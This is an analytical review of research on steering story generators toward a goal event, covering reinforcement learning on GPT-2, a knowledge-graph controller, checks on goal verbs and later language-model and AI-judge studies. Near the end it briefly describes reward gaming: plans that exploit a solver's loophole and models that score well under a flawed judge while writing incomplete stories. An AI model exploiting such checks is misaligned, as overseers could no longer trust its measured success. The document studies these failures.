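The lengths are supposed to cover only stories that reached the goal, but the baseline's figure of about fifteen sentences probably includes failures. Otherwise, nearly all its successes would have come in the last sentence or two. The figures for GPT2-RS are more informative. Suppose that every new sentence has the same chance of containing the goal verb, whatever came before it. For admire, a goal rate of 41.95% then implies a chance of 3.6% per sentence, compared with 1.2% for the baseline, and successful stories would average 8.3 sentences including the opening. The actual average was 8.7. For discover, the expected average is 8.5 sentences and the actual average was 9.7. GPT2-RS may therefore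 just use goal verbs more often, without building up to them. The 2019 lengths fit the same assumption about equally well, so average length is weak evidence of a developing plot in either system.

Perplexity hardly changed, but repetition fell by a factor of seven to ten. In one published story, the baseline has someone "taken into custody" six times, while GPT2-RS continues the same opening with sentences such as "I kept saying i kept from murdered like an fleas". This contrast could come partly from different sampling settings. During training, GPT2-RS drew each token from the 1,000 most probable ones, a setting Alabdulkarim and colleagues chose to reduce repetition. They specify no setting for the baseline's stories. If the baseline drew from a shorter list, it would repeat itself more often, leaving few chances to mention love. Some of the gain in goal rate might then come from the sampling.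 Running the baseline with the same 1,000-token setting would show whether it does.

The program may also have missed some successes. In the published stories for "discover", both models use "find" well before the end, although this verb belongs to the goal class and should have stopped the story.

### What the judges preferred

Alabdulkarim and colleagues recruited 64 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to compare five pairs of stories, which gives about 32 judgments for each pair of models on each goal. Participants could choose either story or declare a tie, and many judgments were ties.

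The vote counts here are calculated from the published percentages and combine both goals. The baseline beat GPT2-RS 28 to 7 on grammar, 29 to 10 on whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours, and 25 to 13 on plausible order. GPT2-RS won only on avoiding repetition, 31 to 14. The paper marks every difference between models as significant at p < 0.01, even one where wins and losses were equal, so these marks are unreliable. In a sign test on the combined votes, the baseline's lead is clear for grammar and for neighbouring sentences, but its lead on plausible order could be chance (p ≈ 0.07).

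The judges saw only openings from which GPT2-RS had reached its goal, and they still preferred the baseline. In 2019, readers had not rated the trained model significantly below its baseline on anything, but human translators had written the sentences they rated. In both published examples from GPT2-RS, the opening breaks off in the middle and runs into the next sentence, as in "watched by a Rogues ran away", while the other models' openings are complete. If the judges saw the stories in this form, some of their votes on grammar and sense may have been due to this fault and not to reinforcement learning.

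### Comparing the gains in log-odds

The 2019 baseline reached its goals about twice as often as the GPT-2 baseline, so comparing final goal rates would be unfair to GPT-2. Log-odds allow a better comparison, because ideal training with a KL penalty adds the same amount to them whatever the starting rate. With p₀ for the goal rate before training and p₁ for the rate after it, the gain is

log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

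Training raised the odds of admire for GPT2-RS from 0.1674/0.8326 = 0.201 to 0.4195/0.5805 = 0.723, a factor of 3.59, which has a natural logarithm of 1.28. For the 2019 model with its restriction, the odds of admire rose from 0.3552/0.6448 = 0.551 to 0.9429/0.0571 = 16.5, a factor of 30, which has a natural logarithm of 3.40.

| System | Goal | Before | After | Factor on the odds | Gain in log-odds |
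|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model with restriction | admire | 35.5% | 94.3% | 30.0 | 3.4 |
| 2019 model with restriction | marry | 39.9% | 93.4% | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| 2019 model without restriction | admire | 35.5% | 15.8% | 0.34 | −1.1 |
| 2019 model without restriction | marry | 39.9% | 24.1% | 0.48 | −0.7 |
| GPT2-RS | admire | 16.7% | 42.0% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT2-RS | discover | 18.9% | 33.5% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

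The 2019 restricted model gained about 3.2 on average. The same gain would have taken GPT-2 to about 83% for admire and 85% for discover, so GPT-2's lower starting rates explain only a small part of the shortfall. Chance variation in generating 472 stories doesn't explain the shortfall, since it puts a margin of about ±0.3 on each gain for GPT2-RS.

But without its restriction, the small model did worse than GPT2-RS, which improved on both of its goals using only a filter instead of forced verbs. If forced verbs account for the 2019 success, losing them could explain most of the difference between the two systems, regardless of model size.

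### What changed besides the model

| | 2019 model with restriction | GPT2-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LSTM encoder-decoder | GPT-2, pretrained on web pages |
| Corpus | Film plots resembling soap operas | Science fiction plots |
| Output | Event tuple | Sentence of up to twenty tokens |
| Goals | admire, marry | admire, discover |
| Choice of verb | Forced from the next cluster | Filtered from twenty candidates |
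| Algorithm | REINFORCE without a KL penalty | PPO with a KL penalty |

The change of goal matters least, because the gap is just as wide for "admire", which both experiments used. The other changes happened together, so the results don't separate their effects.

The KL penalty probably did not limit GPT2-RS to its 42% goal rate. A model that writes like the baseline but always puts a goal verb in the next sentence has a KL divergence from the baseline of −log p, where p is the baseline's chance of doing so. With p at 1.2%, as estimated above for admire, the divergence is 4.4, below the target of 6, so the penalty allowed a much higher goal rate.

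The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, is a more likely cause. It was 7.07 × 10⁻⁸ for GPT2-RS. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe their settings as similar to those of Ziegler and colleagues, who used 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ to train a writing style and 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ for summaries. The GPT2-RS rate is exactly a hundredth of the summary rate, so it may be a deliberate reduction or a misprint in the exponent. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) used 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, about 200 times the GPT2-RS rate, for PPO runs on the same size of GPT-2 with the same KL target.

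More training could compensate for smaller steps, but GPT2-RS seems to have had less of it. The runs in *Aligning language models with human preferences* took about five days on two V100 graphics processors, while a GPT2-RS run took about eight hours on one. The GPT2-RS paper gives the length of a run as 20 epochs in one place and 40 in another. If the published learning rate is correct, training may have stopped long before the policy came near its optimum. The paper does not report the final KL divergence, which would have shown how far the policy had moved.

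Ziegler and colleagues had changed GPT-2 much more, using PPO on a version with 774 million parameters, more than six times the size of GPT2-RS. They trained it to continue text in a given style, such as positive or descriptive, and human judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 to include a chosen word, which is a closer parallel to a goal verb. The nine words ranged from "US", which appeared in 0.7% of the model's texts, to "amusing", which appeared in 0.006%. They tried REINFORCE, PPO and their own method, and also trained for topics and tones. REINFORCE and PPO sometimes brought the success rate close to 100%, but quality and variety fell severely. In one test of PPO where the goal was very positive text, 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the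 same sentence.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried supervised training. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing" and trained GPT-2 on most of them. At the point in training when the model best predicted held-out examples, 56% of its own texts contained the word. Further training raised the share, but the model began to memorise its examples. Going from 0.46% to 56% is a gain of 5.6 in log-odds, more than four times the best result for GPT2-RS. The smallest GPT-2 can therefore change a great deal, but it is difficult to bring the share close to 100% without damaging the model's writing.

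These results partly support Alabdulkarim and colleagues' description of pretrained models as hard to control. Their experiment shows that one adaptation of the 2019 method to full sentences worked poorly, but not that the method fails because a model is large or pretrained. The wording in their introduction, "does not directly translate", is closer to the evidence than the claim in their conclusion.

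### An experiment that would isolate size

The most useful first step would be to train the same small GPT-2 to write event tuples, using the film corpus, goals and forced verbs from 2019. A goal rate near 94% would mean that neither pretraining nor the model's 117 million parameters had prevented the method from working, leaving full sentences and the weaker filter as the main suspected causes. A rate near 40% would suggest that the cause was GPT-2 itself or the way it was trained.

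Isolating the effect of size would take a second experiment with several sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The corpus, output format, goals, reward and algorithm would stay the same, and each size would need several runs and a search for a suitable learning rate. The outcome measure would be the gain in log-odds. Similar experiments exist for other tasks. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm, and repeated each configuration three times. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) compared three model sizes on a summarisation task, with four runs each.

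No one seems to have done the same for plot goals or repeated the GPT2-RS experiment. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on plot goals as background but does not compare its own story system with that work.

The closest later test of a shaped reward is in travel planning. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to look up flights, hotels and other details and write an itinerary. An itinerary succeeds only if it meets every requirement, including the budget, but the shaped reward also gives credit for meeting some of them. All three first learned from the same successful examples, then went through reinforcement learning with the same data and settings.

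| Parameters | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 26 | 1.90 |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 35 | 1.85 |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 43 | 1.93 |

The largest model gained far more percentage points than the smallest, but all three gained almost the same amount in log-odds. The best reward depended on model size. A reward that began with partial credit and ended with credit only for complete success gave the best results at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but the worst at 7 billion. Even the smallest of these models is more than ten times the size of GPT2-RS, so a shaped reward can work on larger pretrained models. No one has tested whether it can do so for the plot of a story without forced verbs.

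## A small network that chooses among GPT-2's sentences

In their second method, Alabdulkarim and colleagues kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a separate network, KG-DQN, to help choose among its sentences. GPT-2, already fine-tuned on science fiction plots, proposes 25 continuations at each step. KG-DQN has 177,750 parameters, about 0.15% as many as GPT-2. With it, stories reached the goal 91.7% of the time for "admire" and 98.1% for "discover", compared with 42% and 33% for GPT2-RS, the version of GPT-2 trained directly with reinforcement learning.

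Because the controller just reads and ranks sentences, it could work with larger models, such as GPT-3, that companies may offer only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning. But generating 25 candidates per step also gives the system 25 chances to find a goal verb, and a program could exploit those chances without learning anything.

### The story as a knowledge graph

The name combines "knowledge graph" with "deep Q-network", a neural network that estimates the Q-function. The design goes back to *Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2018). In these games the player types commands such as "go east" and reads a description of what happens. A knowledge graph is a set of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The game-playing program used one as a map of rooms, exits and items. It also used the map to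 shorten the list of possible commands, which numbered 562 in the larger games. It normally chose the command with the highest Q-value from the shortened list, and it learned to earn the highest reward over 40% faster than the best alternative.

For stories, a program called OpenIE extracts the triples from each new sentence. If a story contains "Mara finds a map" and "Tom steals the map", the graph holds ⟨Mara, finds, map⟩ and ⟨Tom, steals, map⟩, with "map" as a single node connected to both characters. In Q(s, a), the state s is this graph and the action a is one of GPT-2's candidate sentences.

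The network first gives each node a list of numbers taken from GPT-2's representation of the node's words. A graph attention layer uses learned weights to mix each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and condenses the graph into one list. The network joins this list to a similar one for the candidate sentence, and a final layer turns the two into an estimated Q-value.

The graph can keep track of a character whom the story hasn't mentioned for several sentences, but it is less reliable than in a game. A game's response to each command shows whether the key opened the door, while a story has nothing outside the text to correct a wrong triple. Ammanabrolu and Riedl's program also deleted most facts about the player's situation after every move. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe adding triples but not removing old ones, so the graph may still show Mara with her map after Tom has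 stolen it.

### The training loop and the next-cluster rule

Each step of a training story runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes 25 candidates for the next sentence.
2. The program discards candidates that lack a verb or a complete sentence and trims the rest.
3. It chooses one candidate. With a small probability, initially 10%, the choice is random, so that the network sees some sentences it would not have picked.
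4. OpenIE extracts triples from the chosen sentence and the program adds them to the graph.
5. The program stores the old graph, the sentence, the new graph and the reward in a replay buffer, a memory of recent steps.

After every 100 stories, the program draws a sample from the buffer and adjusts the network by Q-learning. Each estimate moves toward a target, which is the reward plus 0.99 times the highest estimate among the next candidates. A second copy of the network supplies the estimates for the target. The program replaces this copy only every 300 stories, so the target doesn't shift with every adjustment.

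The reward is again the verb score, but its sign matters in a new way because KG-DQN adds up rewards over the rest of the story. In the printed formula, the goal verb scores 0, since it occurs in every story that contains it and log 1 is 0. All other verbs score 0 or less. Sentences before the goal therefore tend to lower the total, and an ideal policy would choose the goal verb as soon as it appeared among GPT-2's sentences. If the program rescaled the scores to be positive, the incentive would reverse. With 0.5 for each ordinary sentence and 1 for the goal, a story that ends at once totals 1, while one that reaches the goal in its fifteenth sentence totals 8 before discounting. An ideal policy would then put off the goal for as long as it could count on reaching it later. The paper doesn't give the values the program used.

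In step 3, the program first drops every candidate that doesn't move from the current verb cluster to the next one toward the goal. If none are left, it takes the candidate with the highest Q-value from the whole set. Suppose the current verb is in cluster 2 and the goal verb is in cluster 5. If three candidates have verbs in cluster 3 and one contains the goal verb, the program drops the goal sentence and takes one of the three. Like the forced verbs of 2019, the rule discourages jumps to the ending. Alabdulkarim and colleagues attribute the length of the finished stories to the clusters, so the rule seems to have applied during testing too.

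The rule requires no training and leaves the network a fairly small role. The paper doesn't explain how the program chooses when several candidates pass, but the Q-value is the natural tiebreaker. If the program uses it, the network chooses among the sentences that pass and makes the choice alone when none do.

### Goal rates with and without the graph

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested two variants. DQN has no graph and uses only the current sentence as its state. KG-DQN-RS uses the trained KG-DQN network but takes its candidates from GPT2-RS. All three systems continued the same 472 openings as before, for up to fifteen sentences. The reported story lengths include the opening and cover only stories that reached the goal.

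| Goal | System | Goal rate | Average length in sentences | Stories that repeat a four-word sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| admire | DQN | 72.25% | 4.54 | 23% |
| admire | KG-DQN | 91.74% | 4.84 | 13% |
| admire | KG-DQN-RS | 94.70% | 5.11 | 4% |
| discover | DQN | 96.19% | 4.56 | 11% |
| discover | KG-DQN | 98.09% | 4.72 | 11% |
| discover | KG-DQN-RS | 98.73% | 4.38 | 5% |

For "admire", the version with the graph reached the goal in 92 more stories than the version without it. For "discover", the difference was nine stories, which could be chance. Removing the graph also removed all memory of earlier sentences and four-fifths of the network's parameters, leaving 36,138. The gain on "admire" could therefore come from the graph, from having any memory, or from the larger network. Testing a network as large as the graph version that read the whole story as plain text would help separate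 these explanations.

In KG-DQN-RS, the network had trained on candidates from the original GPT-2 and worked with GPT2-RS without further training. This shows that the controller can transfer to a closely related model, since both proposers are versions of the same 117-million-parameter network, fine-tuned on the same plots. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' conclusion that their approach is independent of the underlying language model is therefore too strong. The network needs only the text of the candidates, so it could in principle work with a much larger frozen model, but the experiment didn't include one.

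### What 25 candidates achieve without a policy

The baseline in these experiments drew one sentence per step, while KG-DQN chose from 25. A fairer baseline would also draw 25 and take any candidate that contained the goal verb. If none did, it would add a random candidate and continue to the next step. Alabdulkarim and colleagues did not run this baseline, but their figures allow an estimate of its goal rate.

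Suppose that every sentence GPT-2 writes has the same chance h of containing the goal verb, regardless of the others. For "admire", a single story of fifteen new sentences misses the goal with probability (1 − h)¹⁵, which the baseline puts at 0.833. The filter inspects 25 × 15 = 375 sentences, so it misses with probability

(1 − h)³⁷⁵ = 0.833²⁵ ≈ 0.01

Its goal rate would be about 99%. The same calculation for "discover" gives 99.5%. Both figures are higher than KG-DQN's.

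The filter would also produce stories about as long as KG-DQN's. At each step it would have about a 26% chance of finding the goal verb for "admire" and 29% for "discover", so successful stories would average 4.6 and 4.3 sentences including the opening, compared with 4.8 and 4.7 for KG-DQN. The short stories are therefore not evidence that the clusters or the network control the pace of the plot.

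The independence assumption tends to overstate the filter's success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a formula of this kind gives an upper limit when the chance of success varies between prompts. For example, suppose a single story reached the goal 2% of the time from half the openings and 31.4% of the time from the other half. The average would still be 16.7%. With 25 independent stories per opening, the second half would almost always succeed, but the first half would succeed only 40% of the time, for an overall rate of about 70%. Bay and Yearick measured a large effect of this kind in mathematics, where a one-billion-parameter Llama model solved about 27% of problems at the first attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them, but even 256 attempts solved only 88%. Story openings probably vary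 less in how easily they lead to a common verb than mathematics problems vary in difficulty.

The 25 candidates at each step also continue the same story, so once the plot has settled into a series of arrests, most of them may be about arrests. Discarding incomplete sentences reduces the number further. If only twelve usable candidates remained at each step, the estimate for "admire" would fall to 89%, even assuming independence. The filter's actual rate could therefore be above or below KG-DQN's 91.7%.

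The filter should still do well, probably, because whenever KG-DQN reached its goal, one of GPT-2's candidates contained the goal verb. A filter that takes such a candidate at the first opportunity should succeed about as often, unless KG-DQN steers the story into situations where GPT-2 is more likely to write the verb. A learned policy could add that kind of steering, but a high goal rate doesn't show that it did. A chooser can even lower the rate by rejecting goal sentences, as the next-cluster rule is meant to do, and this may be why DQN's goal rate for "admire" was only 72%.

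We therefore cannot judge what the learned policy adds from the goal rate alone. The case for the policy depends on whether its stories are more plausible and have a better order of events than those a simple filter would produce from the same candidates.

### Order and plausibility in the human comparisons

The 64 participants who had compared GPT2-RS with the baseline also judged KG-DQN and its variants. Each entry below gives the votes for the first system, then for the second, out of about 32 judgments per goal. The rest were ties.

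| Comparison | Grammar | Avoids repetition | Plausible order | Sentences make sense together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-DQN and baseline, both goals | 41–7 | 20–11 | 33–13 | 35–10 |
| KG-DQN and GPT2-RS, both goals | 25–6 | 27–10 | 29–15 | 27–13 |
| KG-DQN and DQN, admire | 9–9 | 11–7 | 12–8 | 14–7 |
| KG-DQN and DQN, discover | 11–9 | 8–10 | 10–8 | 9–14 |
| KG-DQN-RS and KG-DQN, both goals | 12–35 | 12–20 | 8–32 | 8–37 |

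KG-DQN clearly beat the baseline on order and on whether sentences made sense together. But its stories were about a third as long, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues observed that longer stories drifted further from their topic. Its largest lead was on grammar, even though the same frozen GPT-2 wrote the sentences for both systems and the reward did not measure grammar. Shorter stories and the removal of incomplete sentences are the most likely reasons for that lead, and they could also explain part of the lead on order. The any-of-25 filter would benefit from both of these factors.

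A filter with no learned policy can also improve the order of events. In an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, *Using Language Models in Causal Story Generation*, Li (2020) used a small GPT-2 to propose several science fiction sentences and removed those that broke rules about verbs. For example, the object of "kill" has to be alive. The program then picked one of the remaining sentences at random. Li reports that the filtered stories did better than unfiltered ones at ordering events sensibly and keeping to a single plot. KG-DQN also beat unfiltered GPT-2 on similar questions, and that could come from its rule about clusters rather than its learned policy.

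The comparison with DQN is more informative because the two systems' stories are of similar length and both had 25 candidates. Alabdulkarim and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the graph is the most important part of the second network, but the votes are much less decisive. In the votes on whether sentences made sense together, KG-DQN led 14 to 7 for "admire" but trailed 9 to 14 for "discover", and either result could easily be chance. The paper also gives the number of openings as 80 in its text but eight in the results caption. If there were only eight, the votes are even weaker evidence about other stories.

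KG-DQN-RS had the highest goal rates, a few points above KG-DQN's, but the judges strongly preferred KG-DQN's stories. They preferred them even on repetition, where KG-DQN-RS scored better on the automatic count.

Two further comparisons would show what the learning contributes. In one, judges would compare KG-DQN's stories with stories from the any-of-25 filter that had the same openings and lengths. In the other, the program would keep the next-cluster rule but choose at random among the candidates that passed. If judges could not tell these stories from KG-DQN's, the trained network would be adding little that readers notice.

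### When the goal verb occurs without the goal event

The published examples raise a more basic doubt about the goal rate. In the "admire" stories, KG-DQN reached its goal with "Hedgwick believes that Blake will survive." KG-DQN-RS reached it with the word "Trusted", and GPT2-RS with two characters who have trouble believing a story. DQN ended with "Alex does not believe her and Cameron does not believe her." These sentences count because VerbNet puts "believe" and "trust" in the same class as "love" and "admire". None of the four endings is about love or admiration, and DQN's negates the verb that met the goal.

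The other goal is just as loose, because VerbNet's *discover-84* includes "see", "hear" and "study". KG-DQN's published story ends when "Blake goes to see Blake", where "see" seems to mean "visit". A goal is easy to reach by accident when its verb class includes a common verb with several senses.

Choosing a narrower verb would solve only part of the problem, because a sentence can mention an event without reporting that it happened. Linguists call this property factuality, which Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, define as whether an event happened or not. Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues (2021), in *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction*, list several ways in which the two come apart. Applied to an invented story whose goal is that Mara marries Tom, they give sentences like these:

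- Negation: "Mara did not marry Tom."
- Negation through another verb: "Mara refused to marry Tom."
- Possibility: "Mara may marry Tom."
- Condition: "If Mara marries Tom, she will lose the farm."
- Counterfactual: "Had Mara married Tom, she would have lost the farm."
- Report: "The neighbours said that Mara had married Tom."

A program that looks for the verb would stop at any of these and record a success, though none of them establishes that a wedding took place. It would also continue past "The priest pronounced Mara and Tom husband and wife", which describes a wedding without using a verb from the marry class.

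The knowledge graph doesn't reliably correct such mistakes. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues found that OpenIE does not adequately handle counterfactuals or negation expressed by another verb. The graph may therefore record a marriage that doesn't happen in the story, and KG-DQN would rate the next sentences as if the couple were married. To catch these cases, they built a program that searches for words such as "may" and "refrain", then checks whether the sentence's grammar connects them to the verb.

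The difference between a goal verb and the event it names matters more when a filter selects from many candidates. Suppose that half of the goal verbs GPT-2 writes describe an event that happens in the story. Under the earlier independence assumption, a filter that stops at the first goal verb would have a measured goal rate of 99% for "admire", but only about half of its stories would contain the event. A filter that continued until it detected the event itself would reach it in about 90% of stories. The gain of roughly 40 percentage points would come entirely from testing for the event instead of the verb. Training has the same weakness if the reward depends only on the verb, since "refused to marry" gets the same reward as "married".

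*Guiding Neural Story Generation with Reader Models* (Peng, Xie, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2021) states the goal as a sentence instead of a verb class. Its program turns the goal into a knowledge graph and, without reinforcement learning, favours continuations whose graphs overlap with it. One part of the overlap score counts matching nodes but not the relations between them, so a story in which Mara sues Tom could score as well on that part as one in which she marries him. Readers can judge the event directly and notice the difference. Peng and colleagues showed readers the goal and two stories, and asked which story better followed a single topic to achieve it. For short everyday stories, 73% of the answers favoured their system and 16% favoured an earlier one that searches for a chain of events between a given start and end.

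Such comparisons show which system does better, but not how often either one succeeds. Measuring how often stories reach a goal event would require a yes-or-no judgment on each story. Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked their participants about grammar, repetition, order and local sense, but not whether the story had reached its goal.

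## Reaching a planned ending with the language models of 2025 and 2026

The networks behind the 2019 and 2021 story generators could not reliably follow instructions, so the only ways to make their stories end in a wedding were to train the networks or to choose among their outputs. Developers now train models to follow instructions before release, so anyone can ask for the wedding in the prompt. Asking is probably enough for a short story with an ordinary ending, but it is less clear whether it works when the ending depends on a long chain of events, or when every character needs a reason to help bring it about.

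### Endings that a program can check

In *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested six models on problems from narrative planning, where programs search for sequences of actions that lead characters to a required outcome. Each problem has characters, places, objects and facts about them, such as who is alive and who has a lamp. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true for it to happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan reaches its ending if each action's preconditions are met when it occurs and the required facts are true after the last action.

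One of the problems ends in a marriage, like some of the 2019 stories. In this version of Aladdin, King Jafar has to marry Jasmine and the genie has to die. The prompt describes the starting situation, the ending and every permitted action. The model outputs a list of actions, and a logic solver called Clingo works through them and updates the facts. This avoids the trouble with verb classes, because if a character refuses to marry, the marriage fact stays false.

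The three problems make different demands:

- *Secret Agent* asks only for a *causally sound* plan, one whose actions are all possible and lead to the ending. The agent has to find the right objects, get past the guards and kill a mastermind. The shortest plan has seven actions.
- *Aladdin* also requires intention. Every deliberate action has to serve an aim that the character already has, and an earlier event has to have given the character that aim. The shortest plan has twelve actions.
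- *Western* adds conflict, in which one character's action would undo something that another character's plan depends on. A parent steals medicine for a child with a snakebite, and the shop owner tries to get it back. The shortest plan with a conflict has six actions.

Each model made 30 attempts at each problem. In a second version of Secret Agent, the model chose one action at a time and the solver returned the result.

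| Model | Secret Agent | Secret Agent with feedback | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 30 | 15 | 6 |

Wang and Kreminski conclude that models at the level of GPT-4 can produce causally sound stories on a small scale, but that intention and conflict require models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, such as o1, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This training does not seem to be sufficient, though, since o1-mini failed all 30 attempts at Aladdin, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. Size may matter here, since OpenAI released o1-mini as a smaller version of o1, but the two models could differ in other ways too.

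Wang and Kreminski did not train any models themselves. The reinforcement learning that gave o1 its ability to reason presumably did not reward particular story endings, such as Jafar marrying Jasmine. In this sense a general ability has replaced training for a particular ending, although reinforcement learning still seems to have supplied much of that ability.

### How the plans fail

Most of o1's failed plans for Aladdin were causally sound, so they did reach the ending. If that holds for the original problem as well as its larger variations, at least nine of the sixteen failures ended with the marriage and the spirit's death. The goal rate would then be at least 23 out of 30, or 77%, compared with a success rate of 47%. These plans failed because they gave the characters no reason for some of their actions. In a typical failure, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes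 the lamp and casts a spell for no reason established in the plan.

Longer chains of events caused a different kind of failure. Wang and Kreminski placed the secret agent on grids of up to 16 by 16 squares, with the gun, the key and the obstacles in random positions. As the grids grew, plans began to skip steps, though they often kept the right overall order. Even with feedback after every move, GPT-4o sometimes walked toward the gun, turned back for the key, then turned toward the gun again and never arrived. Each reversal would have lowered the score from a good value function, which estimates the distance to the goal.

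A checker can have loopholes too. In larger versions of Western, two actions could conflict even if neither took place, and the solver did not check whether such actions were possible. In some of o1's plans, characters only thought about taking the medicine, so they did not have to walk to the shop. No one was training o1 on the solver's results, but doing so would have rewarded these plans.

A language model is a slow way to produce a plan when only a formal plan is needed. Glaive, a conventional planning program, solves the original Aladdin problem in 0.06 seconds, while o1 takes about 100 seconds and 10,000 tokens for one attempt that may fail. But a person has to write out every action and fact for Glaive beforehand. The newest language model in the test dates from early 2025, so later ones may well do better on intention and conflict.

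### From plans to prose

A list of actions is easier to control than a story, because the model picks each step from a menu and never has to put it into words. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) tests very short stories, which are closer to the original problem. A note in the text gives a sentence that should appear a certain number of sentences later. In one example, a goat has to look in vain for another way inside, four sentences after the note. GPT-4 then compared stories from two models and judged which was better at reaching the goal. Often both failed and GPT-4 declared a draw, so the win rate does not measure how often either model reached the goal.

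Goal rates for a specified ending in long prose stories are hard to find in the work of 2025 and 2026, but they would be fairly simple to measure. A researcher could give a model several hundred openings, each with an ending specified in the prompt, and ask readers whether each story reached its ending. The researcher could then generate stories from the same openings without specifying the ending, to get the starting rate. The gain in log-odds would measure the instruction's effect on the same scale as the earlier training results.

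### Rewards from an AI judge

Recent work on reinforcement learning for stories has mostly aimed at quality instead of a particular event. The reward is a score from an AI judge, a language model that reads each story. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rewrite the endings of five-sentence stories after a change near the beginning. In one original story, Kimmy takes a trip to Paris and enjoys the museums and the shops. The new second sentence says that her plane crashed and killed everyone on board, and the model has to replace the ending.

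The reward is based on the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's five stages of narrative: a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of it, an attempt to put things right, and a new stable situation. Selene, a judge model with 8 billion parameters, scores each story from 1 to 5 by how many stages it contains. The model being trained writes sixteen endings for each prompt, and their average score is the baseline.

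For the final evaluation, Liu and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, so that the trained models could not do well by exploiting Selene's mistakes. Gemini gave each story three ratings from 1 to 3, for whether it was logical, whether its events were connected and whether it was complete. The story's overall score was the lowest of the three.

| Model | Untrained | Three examples in the prompt | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
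|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 | 2.21 | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.94 | 2.01 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.43 |

Human-written endings averaged 2.81. Supervised training used such endings as examples, but the models often learned to copy the original ending instead of adapting it. In one supervised model's story, Kimmy and her classmates went shopping after the fatal crash, while the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning described the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean. One of the paper's authors compared 50 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred reinforcement learning to supervised training in 72% of them. This supports Gemini's ratings, but it is one person's opinion of very short stories.

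None of these ratings measures whether a story reaches a fixed final event. The completeness rating comes closest, since it checks whether the new version has the same stages as the original. But Todorov's last stage can be any new stable situation, so a story of illness can be complete whether the patient dies or recovers.

### What happens with a worse judge

The result depends heavily on the judge and what it scores. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with several other rewards and had Gemini rate the results.

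| Judge and reward | Logical | Connected | Complete | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.08 |
| Selene, narrative stages | 2.79 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Prometheus, narrative stages | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 2.06 |
| Prometheus, overall quality from 1 to 3 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Prometheus, overall quality from 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 2.94 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Selene, overall quality from 1 to 3 | 1.82 | 2.08 | 2.78 | 1.76 |

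When Selene scored overall quality instead of narrative stages, training left the model worse than no training, mostly in logic. The likely reason is that Selene's logic ratings, which the model was trained to improve, had little to do with what people recognise as logical. Liu and colleagues had compared the judges with three human annotators on 200 stories. Selene's ratings for logic had essentially no correlation with the annotators' (−0.05), while its scores for narrative stages had a correlation of 0.39.

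The 1-to-5 reward failed in a less obvious way. The model trained on it scored slightly higher than the human writers for logic and connection, but its stories became much less complete. Without the completeness rating, it would have ranked as the best model. A wedding story could go wrong the same way if the judge rewarded sensible sentences and nobody checked whether the couple married.

### A reward that includes an outline

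In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen to continue a story from its earlier plot, its character profiles and an outline of the key events to come. A 32-billion-parameter model judges the results by comparing two continuations, writing an analysis and naming the better one. Its criteria include following the outline, coherence, originality and emotional engagement.

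The judge learned from the preferences of professional screenwriters and from pairs of stories on which several leading models agreed. On 500 new pairs, where guessing would give 50%, it chose the same story as the screenwriters 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with them 62.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a conventional reward model, which gives a score without any analysis, 54.1%.

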